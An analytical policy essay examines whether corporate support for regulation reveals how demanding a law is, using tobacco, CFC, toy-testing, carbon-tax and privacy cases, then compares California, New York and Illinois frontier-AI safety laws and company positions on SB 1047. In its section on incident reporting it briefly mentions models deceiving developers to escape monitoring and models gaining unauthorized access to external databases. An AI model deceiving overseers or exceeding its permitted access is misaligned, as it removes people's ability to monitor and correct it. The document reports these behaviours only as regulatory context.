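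Philip Morris endorsed the law, then helped to block one of its main requirements 16 years later. Its chief executive's letter endorsing the bill had expressed reservations about the bill's effect on free speech, and FDA made the mistakes that the courts objected to. But endorsing the statute did not commit Philip Morris to accepting the rules that the agency would write under it.

### DuPont and the chemicals that destroy ozone

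DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the 1930s as safer refrigerants than ammonia. They became a billion-dollar-a-year product, with DuPont as the world's leading producer. From 1975 to 1986, after scientists linked CFCs to ozone damage, DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls and publicly denied that the evidence justified cutting production. From 1986 to 1988, according to Smith (1998), it instead lobbied governments to agree quickly on a binding treaty.

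Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that DuPont came to support international regulation of CFCs largely because of profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers more lucrative markets in alternative chemicals. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation in the United States. A US law alone would have restricted DuPont at home while foreign producers kept selling CFCs elsewhere, so a treaty was better for the company.

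In its position statement, DuPont (1986) complained that neither the market nor government policy had provided the incentives needed to bring the alternatives into use. Buyers had little reason to redesign their equipment for a more expensive chemical while the cheaper one was still available.

An invented example shows how much a ban can raise a firm's profit. Suppose that buyers use 100 tons of a CFC and its maker earns $50 a ton, or $5,000. The maker would earn $500 a ton on a substitute, but nobody buys it because it costs much more. If a ban removes the CFC and half of the buyers then buy neither chemical, the maker sells 50 tons of the substitute and earns $25,000, five times what it earned before. This requires the maker to have a substitute ready and to keep competitors from taking that market.

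The Montreal Protocol, a treaty of September 1987, froze CFC production at 1986 levels. It then required a 20% cut by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In March 1988 DuPont said a 50% cut was not enough and called for a total phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

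Nearly twenty years later, DuPont told a House committee that it had made this commitment "voluntarily and unilaterally" after evaluating new scientific findings. The findings were real and important, but governments had agreed to halve production six months before the commitment, so DuPont was giving up a business that the treaty had already put into decline. Strategic accommodation can't explain why DuPont asked for twice that cut, because a company that only wanted to avoid something worse would have stopped at 50%. Profit from the substitutes or sincere alarm about the ozone layer could explain the request.

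DuPont was much less enthusiastic about phasing out CFCs quickly. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phase-out forward to July 1, 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", in a statement collected by the Cry Wolf Project. This position was consistent with making money from substitutes, because DuPont would have lost customers if a ban took effect before it could supply the substitutes. Governments agreed later that year to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to the start of 1996, six months before the date DuPont had warned about.

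The treaty's strength therefore depends on when someone measures it. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and credits the revisions from 1988 to 1995 with improving it. An observer in 1987 could have cited DuPont's support as proof that companies back modest rules, but by 1996 the same support seemed to prove that they back strong ones.

Much of the burden fell on DuPont's customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that appliance manufacturers had planned to meet new energy-efficiency requirements with better CFC-based insulation, and that car air conditioners depended heavily on CFCs. The appliance industry was relying on DuPont for a replacement refrigerant. The change was easier for other users, such as makers of food packaging, whose spokesman expected substitutes to cost slightly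 more, with no noticeable increase for consumers.

### Mattel and outside testing of toys

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price had six recalls involving more than 2 million toys, part of a wave of recalls over lead. The next year Congress set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, which manufacturers use to soften plastic. According to a 2011 summary by Adler, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the law also required independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under before companies could sell them.

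After the recalls, Congress was under heavy pressure to act, so Mattel could gain little by opposing a testing law but a good deal by influencing its details. Reason's *Plastic Politics* says that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for a provision that let companies use their own laboratories if the CPSC approved them as "firewalled", meaning protected from pressure by the rest of the company. *Plastic Politics* is a hostile opinion piece, and lobbying for one provision is a weaker form of support than endorsing the law, but Mattel was undoubtedly the first to benefit from the provision.

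In August 2009 the CPSC approved its first firewalled laboratories, all seven of them Mattel's. *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the decision as made "quietly". The CPSC approved four more in 2010, two of them Mattel's. In Compliance Magazine put the total at 11, compared with nearly 250 independent laboratories. Nine of the 11 therefore belonged to the company whose recalls had helped to bring about the law.

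Mattel had a case for testing toys in its own laboratories. They had to meet the same accreditation standard as independent ones, and a CPSC spokesman said Mattel had proved that they were insulated from corporate influence. Mattel blamed outside vendors for the recalls and said that owning laboratories let it test more than any other toy company. The Center for Environmental Health's *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*, a 2009 news report, noted that Mattel had had no lead recalls since.

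Jill Chuckas, who made baby bibs at home in Connecticut, was unconvinced. "Their labs were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with," she said in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Independent laboratories also depend on manufacturers for their fees, but a laboratory with many customers can afford to lose one, which makes it somewhat more independent than a manufacturer's own.

Testing was hardest on small makers because its cost is largely fixed for each design, and they sell few copies of each. The CPSC now lets registered small-batch makers skip outside testing for some rules, according to its *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing*. In the law's first years, though, the company with the most recalled toys could comply most easily. It also paid a $2.3 million penalty, about a dollar per recalled toy.

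The testing rule was strict, but whether it was strict for Mattel depended on one clause about who could run the test. The Illinois AI law forbids auditors from having a financial tie to the developer. An amendment like Mattel's would have kept the audit requirement but made it much weaker.

### ExxonMobil and a tax that never came

ExxonMobil has publicly supported a tax on carbon emissions for years. In June 2021 the British broadcaster Channel 4 aired a recording of Keith McCoy, one of the company's senior lobbyists in Washington, talking to Greenpeace activists he believed were headhunters. Volcovici (2021) reported in *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* that McCoy called the tax a "nonstarter". He said supporting it was useful because "it gives us a talking point" when people ask what the company is for.

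Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) gives a fuller and less damning account. McCoy also said that ExxonMobil would show its support if lawmakers would "put forth a bill". He may have meant both statements, since the company could have been willing to accept a carbon tax and also confident that lawmakers would never impose one.

In a letter inviting McCoy to an interview, the House Oversight Committee (2021), which Democrats controlled, treated his recorded remarks as an admission that the company's support was a publicity stunt. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace's investigators for the unedited video so that people could judge the context. ExxonMobil's chief executive disavowed McCoy's remarks.

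McCoy was talking to people who might offer him a job, so he had a reason to exaggerate how shrewd he was, and his opinion of the company's motives deserves some skepticism. His claim about the tax's chances is easier to accept because Congress has never passed a carbon tax, and no such bill was close to passing in 2021.

HuffPost reported that many environmentalists suspected ExxonMobil of backing the tax to head off climate policies that were more likely to pass. The company's other commitments leave that possibility open. From 2017 it supported a plan for a tax starting at $40 a ton, proposed by the Climate Leadership Council, a group founded by former Republican officials. The plan would also have removed much existing regulation of carbon emissions, so the tax rate alone isn't enough to judge its strength.

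A tax of that size would be a fairly strong measure, but ExxonMobil risked almost nothing by supporting it while it had no realistic chance of passing. Listing ExxonMobil as a supporter of demanding climate policy would therefore be accurate but misleading. DuPont's support in 1988 was more informative, even though it may also have been self-interested, because governments had already signed a treaty and could tighten it.

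### Amazon, Microsoft and state privacy laws

Of the five cases, Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 is the clearest example of large companies backing a weak law that passed. Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had drafted the original bill. Microsoft also supported it. The law lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and refuse targeted advertising and the sale of their data, but they must make these requests to each company separately.

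Enforcement is also light. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the original law required the office to give a company 30 days to fix a violation before suing. The maximum penalty is $7,500 per violation.

Amazon and Microsoft had reason to expect stricter laws in other states. California had passed a broader law in 2018, and its voters strengthened it in November 2020 and created an agency to enforce it. In Washington State, where both companies are based, privacy bills had repeatedly failed, largely because legislators disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. A Virginia law without that right could help the companies beyond Virginia, since other states could copy it, and several did.

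Unlike the others, this case has an outside assessment that grades many similar laws on one scale. In *The State of Privacy* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and US PIRG, a consumer group, graded the privacy laws of 14 states. Virginia received an F and California a B+, the highest grade given. Both groups campaign for stronger privacy laws, and their criteria favor a right to sue, so a company's lawyers would grade differently. But those lawyers would have trouble devising a reasonable scale that rated Virginia's law stricter than California's.

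Virginia's privacy law cost companies little compared with California's, and it exempts most small ones. It generally applies only to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Virginians, or 25,000 if they earn more than half of their revenue from selling personal data. Consumers must do much of the remaining work, since they have to find out which companies hold their data before they can object.

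### Why famous cases give no base rate

People remember these cases because the companies' support was surprising or suspicious, so the proportion of strong laws among them is a poor guide to whether the next law a company endorses will be strong. A tobacco company asking for regulation makes a good story, while a company that quietly supports a sensible law, or opposes a strict one as everyone expected, does not.

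Suppose a company supports 200 of 500 strong bills and 200 of 500 weak ones. It supports 40% of each, so its support is no evidence of a bill's strength. Suppose writers then describe one in five of the weak bills it supported, because those illustrate corporate influence, but only one in twenty of the strong ones. The well-known cases will be 40 weak bills and 10 strong ones. A reader who relies on them will think that 80% of the bills the company supports are weak, when the real figure is 50%.

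The public evidence comes disproportionately from companies with bad reputations. Litigation over the harm Philip Morris had done forced it to release its files, and activists targeted ExxonMobil because they already distrusted it. Similar documents from less notorious companies mostly remain private, including any that would show a company sincerely asking for a strict law.

Even a complete list of laws that companies supported would not be enough to show what their support reveals about a law's strength, because the likelihood ratio also depends on the bills they didn't support. For example, the list would omit the law that made flights smoke-free, which legislators won despite vehement opposition from the tobacco industry. Glantz and colleagues call it the one unequivocal success against tobacco in Congress.

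Macedoni and Weinberger's lobbying reports aren't hand-picked in this way, but they don't include a measure of how strict each rule was. Privacy law might allow a better test. A researcher could record the positions of Amazon, Microsoft and others on every state privacy bill, including those that failed, and compare them with strictness grades assigned by someone who didn't know those positions.

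Even a few selected cases can disprove a universal claim. DuPont's support for ending CFC production shows that companies sometimes endorse demanding rules, and Virginia's law shows that a company's support doesn't guarantee a rule is demanding.

| Case | What the firm backed | What it wanted to avoid | How demanding the rule was | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris, tobacco | FDA regulation without a power to ban cigarettes | A stricter law from a later Congress | Broad powers, but courts still block the picture warnings | All manufacturers, and probably Marlboro's challengers most |
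| DuPont, CFCs | A treaty, then a total phase-out | American limits that spared foreign rivals | A 50% cut at first, later a ban | Mainly industries that used CFCs |
| Mattel, toy testing | Approval to use its own laboratories | Outside testing of all its toys | Strict for most makers, more flexible for Mattel | Small makers above all |
| ExxonMobil, carbon tax | A tax with little chance of passing | Possibly other climate rules | No tax passed | Nobody |
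| Amazon and Microsoft, Virginia privacy | A law that only the state can enforce | Stricter laws and private lawsuits | Weak, with an F from EPIC and US PIRG | Companies lightly, with much of the effort left to consumers |

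## What the enacted state AI laws require and whom they cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to compare duty by duty. Only California's SB 53 is in force so far. New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

### The three laws compared

California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. The laws call a company above the computing threshold a *frontier developer*, and one that is also above the revenue threshold a *large frontier developer*. The revenue counted is from the previous calendar year and includes that of companies the developer controls or that control it. The comparison below relies on the statutory texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as finally amended, and the final bill from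 the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety plan (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but with practices described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
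| Report on each new model | Basic facts from all frontier developers, plus risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation, anonymous channel at large developers, help for employees who sue | None | No retaliation, anonymous channel at large developers |
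| Maximum fine (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Liability for harm | No immunity | No immunity, and no private lawsuits under the act | Same as New York |
| Registration and state fees | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with plans and audits a year later |

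Published summaries of the New York law disagree because legislators rewrote it after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She had complained that the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists an audit duty and a start date of July 2027, neither of which is in the final text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but that limit applies only to the first violation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly notes that the final version omits audits and whistleblower protections.

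Lawyers also disagree about how well the three laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized". The second description is more accurate, since much of the wording is identical. A developer could satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to do so wherever their customers are, much as global companies applied Europe's GDPR worldwide. A stricter rule in one state can therefore change what these companies do in other states.

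### What the safety plans add

The California and New York legislatures both wrote into their laws that major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. Requiring these companies to write a plan therefore added little, but the laws also require them to follow it, and the state can enforce that requirement.

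A plan has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using them internally. The laws don't specify what the developer must decide on these subjects. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California has no substantive safety standard a frontier model must meet before release.

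Suppose a developer's plan promises that two outside teams will test any model able to help with biological weapons. Under a voluntary plan, the developer could skip one of the tests to keep up with a rival and risk only its reputation. Under SB 53, skipping the test could bring a fine. But the developer could change the plan to require only one team, as long as it published the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. It might release the model before the public learned of the change.

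The law therefore prevents a company from quietly abandoning its plan but still lets it weaken the plan openly. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should make vagueness somewhat riskier.

Voluntary commitments keep changing, which makes the comparison harder. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies that points toward a self-regulatory standard. The state can enforce such a commitment if a company writes it into its published plan. If the commitment appears only elsewhere, the company can drop it without breaking its plan, although all three laws forbid materially misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

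### Reports, whistleblowers and audits

Leading developers also published safety reports on their models before any law required them, and those documents count as compliance under all three laws. The deadline is new, and requires a developer to publish by the time it releases the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before publishing its model card, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 that summer. A similar delay could now lead to a fine in California, unless the company could show that the early release was mainly for testing.

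Reporting incidents to the state is newer work for developers, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. Developers might not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived them.

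Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Summaries are due every three months by default. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule itself, while New York requires the regulator to agree to one. The summaries stay confidential, but they give officials information about models that the public may never have seen.

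California's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them sues and shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. A voluntary policy against retaliation would not normally give an employee those advantages in court. Illinois's law has a similar ban on retaliation but doesn't include these provisions. It also adds safety reports to the state's general whistleblower law.

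The Illinois audit adds the most to what developers do voluntarily. They already let outsiders test some of their models, and all three laws require them to disclose how much outsiders were involved. In Illinois, an auditor will also examine the company itself, including whether the executives responsible for its safety plan have enough authority to carry it out. The company cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result, but it can redact the report before giving it to the state.

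Illinois lets a developer comply with SB 315 by following federal requirements, but only if those include a comparable independent audit. In California and New York, federal rules can replace only the duty to report incidents.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and the government verifying their claims. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting companies choose their safeguards, but it applies less well to verification. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services reports to review, but no power to inspect a developer's systems or send in an auditor.

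### Fines and compliance costs

The fines are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. At that rate, it takes in $3 million, the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, in less than five minutes. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take about 80 minutes. For fines to reach 1% of that developer's annual revenue, a state would have to prove about 67 violations and win the maximum for nearly all of them.

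A lawsuit by a state attorney general could still hurt a company's reputation or reveal damaging documents. If a company violated its safety plan, that might also help someone suing it over an injury, since none of the three laws shields developers from liability under other laws. But for a company that cared only about the fine, paying it would often be cheaper than delaying a major release.

There are few solid estimates of compliance costs, partly because the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. As a hypothetical example, a developer that needed 40 extra employees at $400,000 each and a $4 million audit would spend $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, 0.1% for one with $20 billion and about 0.006% for Alphabet. A company that already did most of this work would spend less.

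New York and Illinois will also divide the cost of running their programs among large developers "pro rata", a term neither law explains. Suppose a program costs $8 million a year and covers eight companies. If they split the cost equally, each would owe $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the smallest would owe far less. The formula regulators choose will affect how much each competitor pays, although the amounts are probably too small to matter much.

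### The accusation that Anthropic sought capture

In October 2025, David Sacks responded to an essay by Jack Clark about his fears of advanced AI by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. At the time, SB 53 was the only one of the three laws that a governor had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

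Amodei's second point is stronger than his first. Start-ups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but Anthropic could gain from losing start-ups that train competing models. He also described the exemption a little too broadly. Companies below $500 million are exempt from the heavier duties, but any company that trains a large enough model still has some duties.

In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people seeking regulatory capture of using dubious studies to frighten the public so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Anyone can download and modify the weights of these models.

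Investors have often objected to the cost of regulation rather than to capture. Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in September 2025, argued that proposals in California and New York would impose complex, costly procedures, and that the burden outside those states would far outweigh the local benefits. A law could impose such burdens even if no company had captured it.

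Some people who want more regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects the view that AI needs no rules but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, capture would produce a law that requires too little of the leading companies, whereas Sacks worried about excessive demands on their rivals.

### Who carries the burden

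The computing threshold already excludes most start-ups. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A start-up that can't spend that much can't become a frontier developer, and start-ups that build on another company's model don't need to train one that large themselves.

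A company that can afford to train a model these laws cover but has revenue below $500 million has only light duties. It must publish seven basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also require it to respect whistleblower protections. The fines in the table don't apply to it. The text of these laws therefore gives very little support to the claim that they price small developers out of the market.

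The laws probably give Anthropic little advantage over other large developers. A company with an established safety team would probably find compliance cheaper than one building a team from scratch, but nearly all of the cost is fixed, and it is small compared with what these companies spend on a single model. A large developer is unlikely to leave the market over $20 million a year, so its competitors could not expect to charge higher prices. The laws also don't require approval before release, so rivals don't have to wait for officials to review a model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current registration, but registering involves filing ownership and contact details and paying a fee, not passing a safety test.

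The theory that the endorsers profit by raising rivals' costs fails Salop and colleagues' test for California and New York. It is slightly more plausible in Illinois, where an audit could be a real expense for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold.

More companies will cross the $500 million revenue threshold as they grow. One with $100 million in revenue that doubles every year would pass it in a little over two years. In the invented example, its compliance cost would then jump by up to $20 million, even if its revenue were only $1 million over the threshold. In Illinois, the audit duty begins 90 days after a company first qualifies. The computing threshold will also cover more developers as chips improve. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the $139 million training run will cost about $35 million after four years.

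The $500 million threshold may discourage a few companies from growing past it, but a developer spending over $100 million on a single model presumably hopes to earn far more than that. The larger problem may be that a fixed number stops identifying the most dangerous models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold set too broadly would burden relatively harmless models.

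All three laws cover open-weight models, because releasing weights for others to copy and modify counts as deploying a model and none of the laws exempts it. But they don't require developers to monitor everyone who downloads a model or to withdraw copies already in circulation, which would be nearly impossible. A small company that fine-tunes a large open model appears not to be covered, because the definitions are based on the computing that the developer itself used. A large open-weight developer faces some extra difficulty, since it must explain how it manages catastrophic risk even though users may be able to remove its safeguards, but this is far from the elimination LeCun described.

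Later laws could threaten open models more than the present ones do. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly, according to Moses. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on shutdown mechanisms, mandatory independent verification and auditors embedded in companies. A shutdown rule that covered downloaded copies could make it impossible to release the most powerful models openly. The present laws contain no such rule, so it would be unfair to judge a company's support for them as if they did.

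California's legislators left room to cover more developers, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the thresholds each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's regulator can add reporting and publication duties without the legislature. The accusation of capture would become much more plausible if Anthropic or another large developer pushed to lower the computing threshold without evidence that smaller models had become dangerous.

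The argument that companies made the laws too lenient has better support. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, and the finished law has small fines and doesn't require an outside audit. But a law can also be lenient because legislators wanted to learn more before requiring more, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend, or because a governor would have vetoed anything stricter. The law's text alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from industry capture.

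Companies can also influence how officials apply a law after it passes. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to settle how much detail safety plans need, how to sort incident reports and which companies the rules should cover. The people who understand these questions often move between developers, research groups and government. One writer of their report has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI. Such moves don't prove improper influence, and the state needs people with technical knowledge. But if officials accept vague safety plans, SB 53 will weaken without any change to its text.

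## Company positions on AI bills from 2023 to 2025

The leading developers began asking for regulation before legislators had proposed much of it. When legislators wrote bills, the companies became more cautious, and several bills changed a great deal while the companies were commenting on them.

### Licensing in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI models. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. A licensing law would have been stronger than any of the state laws enacted since, because none of them requires developers to wait for official approval.

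The next month, Time magazine reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with heavy obligations. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as automatically high risk, and gave their makers a shorter list of obligations.

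OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is better evidence of which binding rules it was willing to accept than Altman's licensing proposal to the subcommittee. The subcommittee had no licensing bill before it, so the proposal committed OpenAI to as little as support for a carbon tax had committed ExxonMobil. In Brussels, the law's wording would determine what OpenAI had to do, and the company asked for lighter requirements. The two positions are still easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested, because the lobbying came first and concerned GPT-3, which was far less capable than the models Altman wanted licensed.

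### SB 1047 before the August amendments

California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, forced developers to take positions on a text that might become law. The text kept changing, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22 alone.

In March, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition against a version of the bill that required a "positive safety determination" before a developer began training a model. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training one, a developer would need the ability to shut it down and a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant, roughly,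 mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, release would also require a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors. After harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted. The committee nonetheless called these requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow.

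Most of the largest companies disagreed. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, that Meta had "concerns" and that IBM opposed it outright. It also found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill or members of trade groups that were, though a company may not share its trade group's position.

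Meanwhile, some opponents argued that the bill would benefit the same companies. Fortune (2024) reported their concern that it could concentrate AI in a few rich firms and stifle start-ups and open-source developers. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, later wrote that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google proved the capture theory "exactly wrong", which slightly overstates the case. Their opposition is good evidence that these companies did not expect to profit from the bill, and so were not behind it. But a law can hurt small firms without helping large ones. Whether SB 1047 would have burdened start-ups depended on its text, and its $100 million threshold excluded nearly all of them.

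The open-source complaint had more substance. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to disable copies that other people had downloaded. But the duty to prevent critical harm also covered many modified versions of the model. Meta was the largest American company releasing powerful models for anyone to download, so it had more reason than OpenAI to fear liability for what strangers did with them.

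### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic's proposal had three parts. Developers of the most expensive models would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish a plan, didn't follow it, or misrepresented it. If a catastrophe happened, a developer whose inadequate plan had contributed to it would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this third part "the core of the proposal".

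Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best. The company had found its own safety plan ambiguous in many places when it first applied the plan to a product launch, and it warned that detailed state rules might lock in bad practices. This is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but a company that dislikes supervision could make it too. Anthropic's liability proposal gives the argument some credibility, because a company trying only to reduce its exposure would have asked legislators to remove liability.

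Wiener announced a large set of amendments on August 15, which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, summarized for supporters. The state could now fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, based on what a sensible developer would have done. Brookings judged that this probably meant less rigor in safety but more legal certainty.

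The comparison below sets Anthropic's main requests against California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that passed.

| What Anthropic requested in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders still possible earlier |
| Let the quality of a safety plan affect liability | Yes |
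| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| Remove a rule requiring uniform prices | Yes |
| Remove identity checks on large buyers of computing | No |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees | No, contractors remained covered |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No |

Legislators also strengthened some parts of the bill. Calvin noted that rules for auditors would now be binding, while the earlier text had provided only for guidance. In the final bill, yearly audits began in 2026 instead of 2028, although a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

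### Two letters on the same day

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the earlier version and its own proposal. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It still worried about the court orders, the audits and the changes it had requested that legislators had refused, but thought the remaining burdens were manageable if the state applied the law sensibly.

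People have often counted this letter as an endorsement. Astral Codex Ten says that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support", but Anthropic never asks Newsom in the letter to sign the bill. A year later, Amodei told KQED (2025) that the company had had "mixed feelings". On the scale of support set out earlier, the letter falls between support if amended and full endorsement.

It is still informative because the amended bill remained demanding. The bill kept the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and fines for later violations could reach 30%. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million, whereas SB 53 later capped fines at $1 million per violation.

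OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill in an August 21 letter. It argued that rules for the most advanced models affected national security and should come from the federal government, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety plans, but Wiener was right that its main complaint was about who should regulate.

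That kind of objection would apply equally to a strict state bill and a mild one, so we can infer very little from it about SB 1047's strength. In the letter, OpenAI also named three bills in Congress that it supported. It said they would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None resembled the licensing law Altman had proposed 15 months earlier.

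OpenAI and Anthropic were assessing the same text, so the bill's strength cannot explain why they disagreed. Someone who read only one of their letters might have concluded that the bill was strict if the letter was OpenAI's, or mild if it was Anthropic's.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered, supported the bill in late August. The trade groups remained opposed. CalChamber (2024) wrote that the amendments had failed to address most of their concerns, above all liability. According to CalMatters (2024), Meta repeated its opposition after the bill passed. The final votes were 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate.

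### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also thought it ignored how people used a model, imposing "stringent standards" on large systems even for basic tasks.

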